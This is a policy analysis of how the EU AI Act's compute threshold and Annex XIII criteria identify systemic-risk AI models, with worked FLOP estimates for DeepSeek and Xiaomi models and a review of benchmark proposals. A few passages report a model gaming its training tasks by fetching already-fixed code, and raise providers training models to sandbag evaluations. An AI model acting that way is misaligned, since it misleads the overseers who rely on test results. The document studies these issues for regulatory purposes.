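Generating synthetic training data can take much more compute than training on it, but that compute counts toward the threshold only if the data are private. Suppose a provider uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 10 trillion takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a second model, with 30 billion active parameters, on the trillion tokens kept takes 6 × 30 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much.

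The Commission justifies the exception by saying that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is sensible for a developer that collects text from the internet and cannot tell who or what wrote it. It is less persuasive for a company that generates data and then publishes it, but the exception's wording seems to cover that company too. Erben and colleagues would have excluded nearly all reusable synthetic data, which they compare to text written by people, but they acknowledge that recital 111 expressly mentions generating synthetic data.

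### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher":

1. A developer trains a large model, or obtains access to one.
2. The teacher answers questions, or calculates how likely each possible next token is in a given text.
3. The developer trains the student to reproduce those answers or probabilities.
4. The student acquires part of the teacher's ability with far less training.

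The probabilities are useful because, besides the one correct continuation that ordinary text gives the student, they show which others the teacher considers reasonable.

Under the guidelines, the student's provider does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher. The teacher's answers are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts if the data are private. The guidelines have no separate rule for probabilities that the teacher calculates during the student's training, but the compute used to calculate them appears to count too under the general rule.

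Take a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A student with 30 billion active parameters learns from it on 10 trillion tokens:

- training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP;
- running the teacher on the same tokens takes 2 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The student's total is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the threshold. Including the teacher's training compute would raise it to more than five times the threshold.

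There are good reasons to leave out the teacher's training compute. Erben and colleagues point out that a student's provider often cannot know how much compute went into a closed model. They mention UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models what people prefer, which drew on 17 models, many of them closed. Counting the teacher's compute in full would also put weak models over the threshold. If the teacher above had ten students, each would be counted at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP or more, including any too small to be useful for more than simple tasks. But leaving the teacher out means a strong student can stay below the threshold even though most of the computation behind its abilities went into training a teacher that exceeds it.

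If a company distils its own systemic-risk model, however, the Commission could treat some of the resulting students as versions of that model, with the same duties. The Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and it mentions distillation as one reason why a model's boundaries are hard to draw. But a student that had its own large pre-training run looks more like a new model. The guidelines do not resolve this, so the exclusion is clearest for students distilled from another company's model.

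### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts. The model tries many problems, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks where the code can be run. Software or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Models trained this way often learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps and to try again when a step fails.

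This and other work after pre-training can greatly improve a model's capabilities with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the improvement can equal that from a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP would need a tenfold gain to perform like one pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP. If the extra training used 1% of the pre-training compute, which is typical, the model's total would be only 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP.

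The Commission's rules cover most of the computation in reinforcement learning. Parameter updates count, and the model's attempts are private synthetic data, so the computation used to generate them should count too, even for attempts that fail. Providers may leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the attempts.

The attempts can account for the largest share of the compute. Erben and colleagues calculate that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on the result, a ratio of 540 to one. A provider that applied the simple formula for training to a system like this would miss more than 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero is far too narrow to be a general-purpose model, but language-model developers have started to use similar methods.

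The threshold does not count computation that takes place after release. A provider or user can let a finished model reason for longer, generate many answers and keep the best, or search through possible solutions. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 49,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is 50 times as much. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute stays the same.

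Erben and colleagues think a threshold for model developers should exclude the computation used to run a model, since the companies that build and run products often decide how much of it to buy. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility. But two models with the same training compute can then differ widely in what they can do, and one model's abilities can vary with how much computation is bought to run it. The Commission will have to choose how much reasoning to allow when it tests a model for designation.

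### Modified models and the one-third rule

A provider can also start with a model that someone else has trained, especially if the parameters are public. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that starts from existing parameters, or merges the parameters of several models, must include the compute that produced them in its total. If it takes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

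Adding together the training compute of merged models can overstate the capability of the result. If a developer averaged the parameters of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the 10^25 threshold, even if it was only slightly better than either original.

Total training compute does not determine who is responsible for a modified model. The Commission considers a company that modifies another's model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, whether or not the original model has systemic risk. For an original trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

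If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed amount replaces the fraction. That amount is one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other model. A company that modifies a large sub-threshold model may therefore become a provider with much less additional compute if it doesn't know the original figure than if it does.

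The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more operations when a model has more parameters, so a fixed amount would have treated small and large models differently. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. When one does, the company that made it has lighter duties than the original provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must document only the modification and the new training data, unless the model is a systemic-risk model, in which case the safety and security duties also apply.

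The compute threshold and the one-third indicator leave a gap. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.15 × 10^25, exceeds the compute threshold. But the modification used less than a third of the original compute, so on this indicator the company is not the provider and has no duty to notify the Commission. The original provider did not make the change and may not know of it. The same gap exists for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the only range in which adding up to a third of the original compute can cross the threshold.

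A more common problem is a modification that uses little compute but is effective. If post-training can improve a model as much as a several-fold increase in training compute, a company can change the model's capabilities substantially while using far less than one third of the original training compute. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the underlying test is whether the modification changes the model significantly. But companies have little warning of this because the Commission's published advice emphasises the one-third threshold.

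The one-third rule doesn't apply when a provider develops its own model further. The later work counts as part of the same model, and its compute adds to that model's total. A provider that starts below the threshold must keep monitoring the total after release and notify the Commission if later training will take it above 10^25.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek combined several of these methods in two models with public parameters. It released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any given token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

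6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold. If all 671 billion parameters were active, the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

The hardware method provides a check on this total. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100 for 16-bit calculations. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run at about a third of that speed, within the usual range of 20% to 60%. Even at 60%, the total would have been only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both inputs come from DeepSeek, but they are consistent with each other.

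R1 required additional compute, mostly for reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of its compute went into post-training. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP was the other 80%, R1's total was about 4.1 × 10^24. An error of 30%, the most the Commission accepts in a provider's estimate, would raise it to 5.4 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues caution that R1 is a single data point, and DeepSeek's total may omit some computation the Commission would count, such as generating private training data. The omitted computation would have to exceed the entire 4.1 × 10^24 estimate to bring R1 above the threshold.

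In January 2025, DeepSeek compared R1 with o1, then OpenAI's leading publicly available reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 led with 75.7% to R1's 71.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 48.9%. These were DeepSeek's own figures for a limited set of tests. OpenAI did not publish how much compute o1 needed, so the comparison doesn't show how much less R1 used.

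DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had helped to produce. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the examples would come to 8 billion tokens, while the original models had trained on trillions. Another company could have done the same without coming near the one-third threshold. It could even have repeated R1's post-training on V3 without crossing it, because post-training that takes 20% of the total compute adds only 25% to the compute already used.

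The Commission could not have designated R1 on its release because the power did not yet apply. If it had, R1 would have been a strong candidate even on the frontier reading, because its results were close to those of a leading model on several demanding tests. In late 2026 it is no longer a strong candidate on that reading, because newer models, including open-weight ones, have overtaken it. It would remain a candidate on the threshold reading because it is more capable than the leading models of 2023. On either reading, the Commission would have had to identify R1 from its performance rather than from a notification.

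## Judging capability without the compute presumption

When the European Commission designates a model below the compute threshold because of its capabilities, it has to rely mainly on evidence under points (a) to (e) of the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024). In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts on this part of the Act. Two of them propose ways to measure capability and to test for dangerous behaviour. They do not represent the Commission's position.

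### Inputs and measurements

Points (a) to (c), on parameters, data and compute, describe inputs to training, which only suggest how capable a model might be. Point (d), on the model's types of input and output, mainly determines which tests make sense. Only point (e), on benchmarks and evaluations, measures what the model can do.

The amount of training data and the number of parameters can be poor guides to a model's capability, as two open-weight models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi show. Xiaomi trained the smaller model, Flash, on 48 trillion tokens and the larger one, Pro, on 30 trillion, according to its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Despite having 60% more data, Flash scored 65.7 on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, against Pro's 72.6. Pro had scored only 58.4 before reinforcement learning, with the same number of parameters.

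Point (a) doesn't specify which parameters to count. Pro has 1.02 trillion in total but only 42 billion active for each token, so it can look enormous or fairly modest depending on the count. The total is a better indicator of how much knowledge the model can store, and the active count of how much computation it does per token. When the Commission compares models, it should at least use the same count for all of them.

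The inputs are still a useful check on the tests. If a model with 3 billion parameters matches the world's best models on a benchmark, its training data may have contained the answers. If a huge model trained on 30 trillion tokens does very badly, the testers have probably made a mistake. Such checks are easiest when the developer publishes everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026) releases the training data, code, logs and 380 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for its models, so anyone can verify points (a) to (c) and search the data for benchmark questions. The largest model has 23 billion active parameters and would need about 72 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

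Until the Commission has the state-of-the-art thresholds mentioned in point (d), it can only compare a model with the best others that have the same capability, such as understanding video.

### One score from several benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, reduce a model's benchmark results to a single number. The idea is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a common factor explains much of the difference between them. They propose six benchmarks:

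| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions with ten options each |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes |
| MATH-level-5 | Solve the hardest problems in a mathematics test |
| HumanEval | Write short programs |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Repair real software |
| MLE-bench (reduced version) | Carry out machine-learning engineering |

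A benchmark should be widely accepted, add breadth to the set, be publicly available and leave room for better models to score higher. It should also be affordable, which in the study means roughly $1,000 and three days of one person's work.

The method has five steps:

1. Run many models on all the benchmarks and put the scores in a table.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average score and dividing by its spread, so that differences in scale do not matter.
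3. Apply principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most.
4. Use these weights to calculate a score for any new model.
5. Compare that score with the score of a reference model that the regulator considers to be on the borderline.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models with the first four benchmarks. With results expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, they obtained:

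score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

The letters stand for the results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, in that order. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. The formula gives it 0.98, or 0.99 before the weights are rounded. After standardisation, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total, so a plain average would produce much the same ranking. The study includes a version close to a plain average for regulators who want something easier to explain.

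The study uses GPT-4o as the cut-off, and nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o itself. This choice was arbitrary, and by July 2025 Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They leave the decision to the regulator because it depends on law and policy as well as measurement. Their method can show how far a model is from the reference, but the Commission still has to decide what "equivalent" means. They also recommend updating the cut-off every six months so that it separates the "most advanced" models from the rest, which fits the frontier reading of the Act.

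The results differ sharply from a classification by compute. DeepSeek-V3, which is below the compute threshold, scored 1.83, well above GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, although it used about twelve times as much training compute, or about four times the threshold. With GPT-4o as the cut-off, DeepSeek-V3 has high-impact capabilities and Llama 3.1 405B does not.

Providers could save money by stopping tests early if a model is clearly too weak. A first screen would exclude models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro from further testing. A second would require at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 before a model takes the more expensive tests. These cutoffs are illustrative. In the study's data, 11 of the 33 models pass both screens, and nine of those 11 reach GPT-4o's score.

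Hobbhahn and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depends on which benchmarks and models are included. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Removing any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and keeping only two benchmarks gave 0.80 to 0.88. With 30 of the 33 models removed at random, the average was 0.81.

A stable ranking is less helpful for a model close to the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, 0.05 below GPT-4o, and about three more correct answers among the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. The 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified is even less precise. If a model solves 70% of 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about ±13 percentage points, compared with ±4 points for all 500 tasks. The Commission could use the 50-task version to exclude weak models, but it should not base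 a contested designation on it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The first component explains only 69% of the variation between models, so a single score can hide an uneven profile, such as excellent programming with poor general knowledge. What the component represents is not fully clear and may change as new models and benchmarks appear. The score also covers only what the six benchmarks test. Coding tasks reveal little about biology, and none of the benchmarks covers sound or video. The researchers call their trial a proof of concept with many known failures, and leave open whether their method is a suitable tool under Article 51(1)(a). In a designation decision, its results would only be part of the evidence under point (e).

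### Tests for dangerous behaviour

A model can be unremarkable overall and still be unusually good at something dangerous. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, therefore recommends classifying models on a combination of general capability and results on safety benchmarks. These benchmarks test for specific harms and are at different stages of development:

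| Risk | State of the tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Fairly mature | Meta's CyberSecEval, which includes tests of offensive skills |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Under development | Tests of whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | Early | MakeMePay, in which one model tries to persuade another to transfer money |
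| Loss of control | Early | The time horizon of the research group METR: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time |

Vanschoren proposes testing in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first take a cheap test of general capability, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model would go on to more demanding safety tests if it did well enough on the first, or if someone intended to use it in a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. Vanschoren would leave the numerical cut-offs for both tiers to an expert group.

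The first tier includes tests for warning signs of manipulation and loss of control, but not of cyber offence or weapons, where they are most needed. A model with modest general ability that was very good at finding software flaws would therefore normally be exempt from further testing, unless it was built for a sensitive field. Adding short cyber and biology tests to the first tier would largely solve this problem.

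Some safety benchmarks measure ability, such as whether a model can carry out an attack, and these fit point (e) of Annex XIII. Others measure how a model responds to harmful requests, which matters differently under the Annex. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, for example, uses prompts designed to elicit dangerous or illegal answers in 12 categories, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. Two models with the same knowledge of chemistry can have very different failure rates because one has learned to refuse.

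A failure rate is poor evidence that a model is as capable as the best ones. It would be more relevant if the Commission had to prove systemic risk separately. For open-weight models, a low failure rate isn't very reassuring either, since users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Vanschoren mentions efforts to test weapons-related abilities in modified models without safeguards, which is a better way to measure what a model can do.

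According to the study, many tests cover only a narrow aspect of safety, and some use questions that other models wrote, which can be unreliable. Fixed tests can also miss unexpected harms, so Vanschoren considers red-teaming by human experts indispensable.

### Open-weight models near the threshold in 2026

Several leading open-weight models were trained with close to 10^25 FLOP, and not all of them are below that threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. The company published the parameters in July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A model with 104 billion active parameters reaches the threshold after 16 trillion training tokens. Xiaomi and DeepSeek used at least 30 trillion for their latest models, so Kimi K3 is very probably above the threshold.

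DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a borderline case. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, which implies 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, about 3% below the threshold. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate expert versions for fields such as mathematics and coding, partly with reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model. The compute from these stages that counts toward the threshold probably puts V4-Pro above it.

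*GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with 40 billion active parameters, which would reach the compute threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. The model may well be below the threshold, but it dates from February 2026, and newer open-weight models have overtaken it.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro was one of the strongest open-weight models of autumn 2026. Its pre-training took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 42 billion active parameters × 30 trillion tokens), which is 2.4 × 10^24 below the threshold of 10^25. Xiaomi also spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the model. At the price cited by Erben and colleagues, $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, that would buy 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to put the model over the threshold.

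The actual amount of compute was probably smaller, because reinforcement learning seems to have yielded fewer operations per dollar than ordinary training. Generating the model's attempts cost about as much as training on them, but generation needs only around a third as many operations per token. However, Xiaomi also ran an intermediate training phase, which adds to the total. Pro is below the threshold on its pre-training figures, but only Xiaomi's records could show whether its full total is too.

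MiMo-V2.6-Flash is clearly below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its pre-training took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its $0.9 million of reinforcement learning would add at most 1.3 × 10^24 at the same price per FLOP. To reach the threshold, the intermediate phase would have needed 49 trillion tokens, more than pre-training used.

### Applying the five criteria to MiMo-V2.6

| Criterion | Pro | Flash |
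|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.02 trillion, 42 billion active | 310 billion, 15 billion active |
| (b) Pre-training data | 30 trillion tokens | 48 trillion tokens |
| (c) Pre-training compute | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) Input and output | Text, images, video and audio in; text out | The same |
| (e) DeepSWE, before and after reinforcement learning | 58.4 → 72.6 | 48.7 → 65.7 |

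On the first three criteria, Pro looks like a large modern model and Flash like a medium-sized one. Neither set of figures proves or disproves equivalence. The fourth criterion shows breadth, so a comparison with other general models is reasonable.

The case depends on point (e), and Xiaomi's published results are a useful start. Xiaomi reports steady gains during reinforcement learning in coding, office workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity. It also trained the models to use software tools over long tasks, which is evidence of autonomy. In the cybersecurity tasks, the model received a real program and a description of a known flaw, and had to construct an input that triggered the flaw. Xiaomi describes this as a foundation for developing working attacks.

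This evidence has two weaknesses. The cybersecurity and visual benchmarks are Xiaomi's own, and scores that rise during training show only that a model has improved. To designate a model, the Commission would have to run Pro, Flash and several leading models on the same tasks under the same conditions.

If matching any one model above the threshold is enough, both MiMo models would almost certainly pass. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, and even DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, scored much higher than Llama in the Joint Research Centre study. If they must match the most advanced models of 2026, the result depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

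DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier by about three to six months in reasoning. At maximum reasoning effort, it beats GPT-5.2 but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap varies by capability. V4-Pro also trails Gemini 3.1 Pro in general knowledge. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, it approaches Claude Opus 4.5, which was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. These are DeepSeek's claims about its own model, and Xiaomi's models may be closer to the frontier or further from it.

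A lag in months has to be converted into a difference in ability before the Commission can judge equivalence. One way is to use METR's time horizon:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Vanschoren cites a doubling time of seven months since 2019 for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. At that rate, frontier models can complete tasks 1.3 times as long as those a model three months behind can complete, and 1.8 times as long as those a model six months behind can. Progress has been faster since 2024. If the doubling time is four months, the ratios are 1.7 and 2.8. A model that can complete tasks three-quarters as long as the best models can could plausibly count as equivalent, but it would be much harder to defend that label for a model that can manage only about a third of the length. The calculation is rough because DeepSeek's estimate concerns reasoning tests, while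 METR's measure mostly concerns software work.

On the available evidence, Pro is an arguable candidate under the frontier reading and Flash is a weaker one. The case for designation would weaken during a long investigation as the frontier advanced, unless Xiaomi released an improved version.

### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose calling a benchmark saturated when the top three models are all within one percentage point of the ceiling. They already suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval was saturated.

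Saturated benchmarks make models look more alike than they are. With the four-benchmark formula, a perfect model scores 4.90, one that gets 98% on every test scores 4.70, and one that gets 95% scores 4.39. The gap between the last two is about the same as between OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview in the original data, but the 95% model makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the 98% model. If the Commission used outdated benchmarks, it could designate a model as equivalent to the frontier when harder tasks would have shown a clear gap.

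The proposed rule may also keep benchmarks in use for too long. A benchmark on which the top three models all score 98% would still count as usable. Some questions have wrong answer keys, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%, and models might never get within one point of 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the Commission lower the ceiling in such cases. The Commission would have to lower it before testing a particular model, or the provider could accuse the Commission of adjusting the rules to get the result it wanted.

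Contamination is a separate problem that occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. The study recommends public benchmarks so that providers can test their own models, but public questions easily end up in training data. It therefore suggests that the regulator keep some test questions hidden. If a model scores 90% on public questions and 70% on equally difficult hidden ones, the Commission should rely on the lower score.

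Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if a model can find the answers during the test. Xiaomi saw this while training MiMo to repair real software. The model was asked to fix an old version of the testing tool pytest, and it installed a newer version and read the corrected code. In other cases it downloaded a fixed file from the astronomy package Astropy and looked up the history of a repaired bug in the web framework Django. All three projects also supply tasks for SWE-bench Verified, so the same shortcuts could inflate a model's score there.

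Xiaomi's precautions would be useful in an official evaluation too. The company cut off network access to published fixes, removed later versions of the code from the project history, and deleted logs and temporary files that might contain the solution. It then had another AI agent search for remaining shortcuts. The agent found many, and the company repeated the process until the agent could find no more.

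### Under-elicited models

Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to bring out its full ability, which is called under-elicitation. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, compared with the 71.5% DeepSeek had reported. It ranked 31st out of 33 models overall, although it was one of the strongest on the list. Its reasoning was so long that it kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer.

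The researchers recognised and disclosed the error. The 7.1% score was an obvious warning sign, because guessing among the test's four options gives 25%. A smaller error would be harder to notice. If R1 had run out of tokens on only one question in five, it would have scored a believable 57%, and a regulator might have concluded that the model was well below the frontier.

How long a model can reason affects how well it performs. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, with only 13 billion active parameters, performs about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. V4-Flash still trails V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. A fair procedure would therefore test each model with several thinking budgets and compare the best results and what they cost.

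Testers can also withhold resources that a real user would have. In CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the model sees the source code of a vulnerable program but does not get a working copy to run. Xiaomi gave its models both, because a human researcher would run the program and watch how it fails. A model that seems harmless when it can only read code might be considerably more capable when it can also run the program.

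Providers have a motive to under-elicit their models' capabilities, since a low score keeps a model out of the upper tier. They could also train a model to do badly on the tests (sandbagging). Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. They also expect reputation to deter providers, since customers would see low scores as a sign of a poor model. The reputation argument is convincing only if providers have to publish the same results they send to the regulator. Otherwise, they can advertise high scores and submit low ones.

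The study's strongest safeguard is that a better result obtained by the regulator should replace the provider's, as long as both used the same methods. The Commission could apply this rule because it has the power to evaluate models itself. It may also have to revisit earlier results because, according to recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, when other companies start to build on it.

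### Abilities that come from the surrounding software

The Commission designates models, but people mostly use them through products. Many products contain a harness, which is software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it repeatedly until a task is finished. A good harness can greatly improve results without changing the model.

In its answers to stakeholders' questions, the European Commission gives the preliminary view that a model's autonomy or use of tools, both covered by point (e), "can be decisive" in designating models behind AI agents, which are products that act on their environment as well as answer questions. A model that scores only moderately on question-and-answer tests could therefore still be a candidate if it can work independently for hours. For the Joint Research Centre score, the Commission would then have to give the last two benchmarks more weight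 than the four tried so far.

Deciding what belongs to the model is difficult. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found that the boundary between models and systems is often unclear. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus an interface and any other components. Under this definition, the skill of using a web browser or a command line is part of the model if the model acquired it in training, but the browser or command line itself never is.

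That distinction suggests a sensible way to apply point (e): provide the tools as test conditions, and judge how well the model uses them. The comparison must use the same conditions for every model. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks, first with only a command line and a file editor, then inside an elaborate product that plans the work and checks each step:

| | Basic tools | Elaborate product |
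|---|---|---|
| Sub-threshold model | 40 tasks | 68 tasks |
| Leading model | 62 tasks | 70 tasks |

Comparing 68 with 62 would be wrong, because most of the apparent lead comes from the product. The sub-threshold model trails in both columns, by 22 tasks with basic tools but only two inside the product.

A provider would argue for the first column because it may have no control over the product and because the Commission designates the model. The Commission could reply that point (e) explicitly mentions tools and that a harness anyone can download is part of how people will use the model. The Commission's argument is stronger when the provider supplies the harness or the software is freely available. It is much weaker if the result depends on one company's private software, or on a product that passes the difficult steps to a more capable model.

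Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer a simple test setup, in which the agent would have a command line, a way to run Python programs and a tool for editing files. They argue that this is enough to find relative differences between models, as long as the regulator keeps the tools reasonably up to date. But a basic harness can exaggerate a gap that almost disappears in ordinary use, as in the hypothetical results above. Testing with both a simple harness and a good public one would show whether this has happened.

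Training can also move abilities from the surrounding software into the model. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 with many small harnesses that had different tools and ways of managing information, so that the model would not depend on any one of them. If such a model also does well in a harness it was not trained with, its provider can hardly attribute the result to the software. The Commission would have a weak case for designating a model whose performance collapses when the harness changes, even if the original product is dangerous.

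## Widely used models of ordinary capability

A model can be much less capable than the best ones and still have tens of millions of users, because it is cheap to run, small enough for a phone or already part of software that people use at work. Two criteria in Annex XIII concern such models. Under point (f), the Commission considers whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, and must presume that it does once 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU have access to it. Under point (g), the Commission considers the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

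### What the 10,000-user presumption settles

The Commission does not need to study the market to apply the presumption. Once it knows that a model has enough registered business users, it can presume a high impact on the internal market unless the provider shows otherwise. It must still weigh the other criteria and decide whether the model's impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models.

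The number of business users is not evidence of a model's ability, since ten thousand companies may choose a model simply because it is cheap. *Catastrophic Liability* names the number of business users and the number of parameters as the only two clear circumstances in which the Commission might find high-impact capabilities, but the presumption based on business users concerns impact.

The threshold is also low, since 10,000 business users are enough for a presumption of high impact under the AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a law on fair competition in digital markets, presumes that a service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers if it has both 10,000 business users and 45 million monthly end-users in the Union. That law presumes a significant impact on the internal market only if the company has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5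 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the service in at least three member states.

The Digital Markets Act also counts only businesses that were active during the year, while the AI Act counts registered businesses that could use the model, whether or not they do. If a cloud platform with 50,000 business customers in the Union adds a model to its catalogue, the model arguably passes the threshold on the first day. A narrower reading would count only businesses that registered to use that particular model. This fits the purpose better, since a model that nobody uses has no impact. The AI Act does not define "business user" either. In the Digital Markets Act, the term covers those who use a service to provide goods or services to end-users. On that definition, a shop that uses a model to answer customers would count, but a factory that uses one only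 for internal reports might not.

Reach had a larger role in earlier drafts of the Act. According to *Statement GPAI AI Act* (2024), from the French AI association Hub France IA, the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed three tiers in October 2023, the third for general-purpose systems with enough business or retail users. By late November, a compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) made reach a separate ground for classifying a model, with the same presumption at 10,000 business users. A provider that met this condition would have had two weeks to notify the Commission. The final Act moved reach to the annex, so passing 10,000 business users creates no duty to notify anyone.

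The November text probably also explains why Article 51(1)(b) contains the disputed words "or an impact". That text required an impact equivalent to the one described in a separate point on reach, which the legislature later deleted. A provider can argue that, by deleting this point, the legislature decided that reach alone is not enough. But the legislature kept the presumption and the reference to impact, which suggests that it wanted the Commission to decide case by case instead of having every widely used model classified automatically.

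### Risks that come from wide use

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the outside studies for the Joint Research Centre, examines risks that a model presents only when many people use it. Chatbots influence what information their users see and how it is framed. If a model's answers lean slightly in one direction, a single answer does little harm, but every user gets the same lean, so the small effects can add up to a change in what a society believes.

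The study gives four examples:

- a political bias, such as a tendency to argue against AI regulation, which sways some users' opinions;
- a gender or racial bias, such as stereotyped characters in the stories a model helps people write;
- a cultural bias towards American norms, which makes societies more alike and serves less-represented groups worse;
- false or misleading answers, for instance about climate change, which leave users with misconceptions.

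None of these requires a model near the frontier. Any reasonably capable language model can have biases, and the number of users determines how far they spread.

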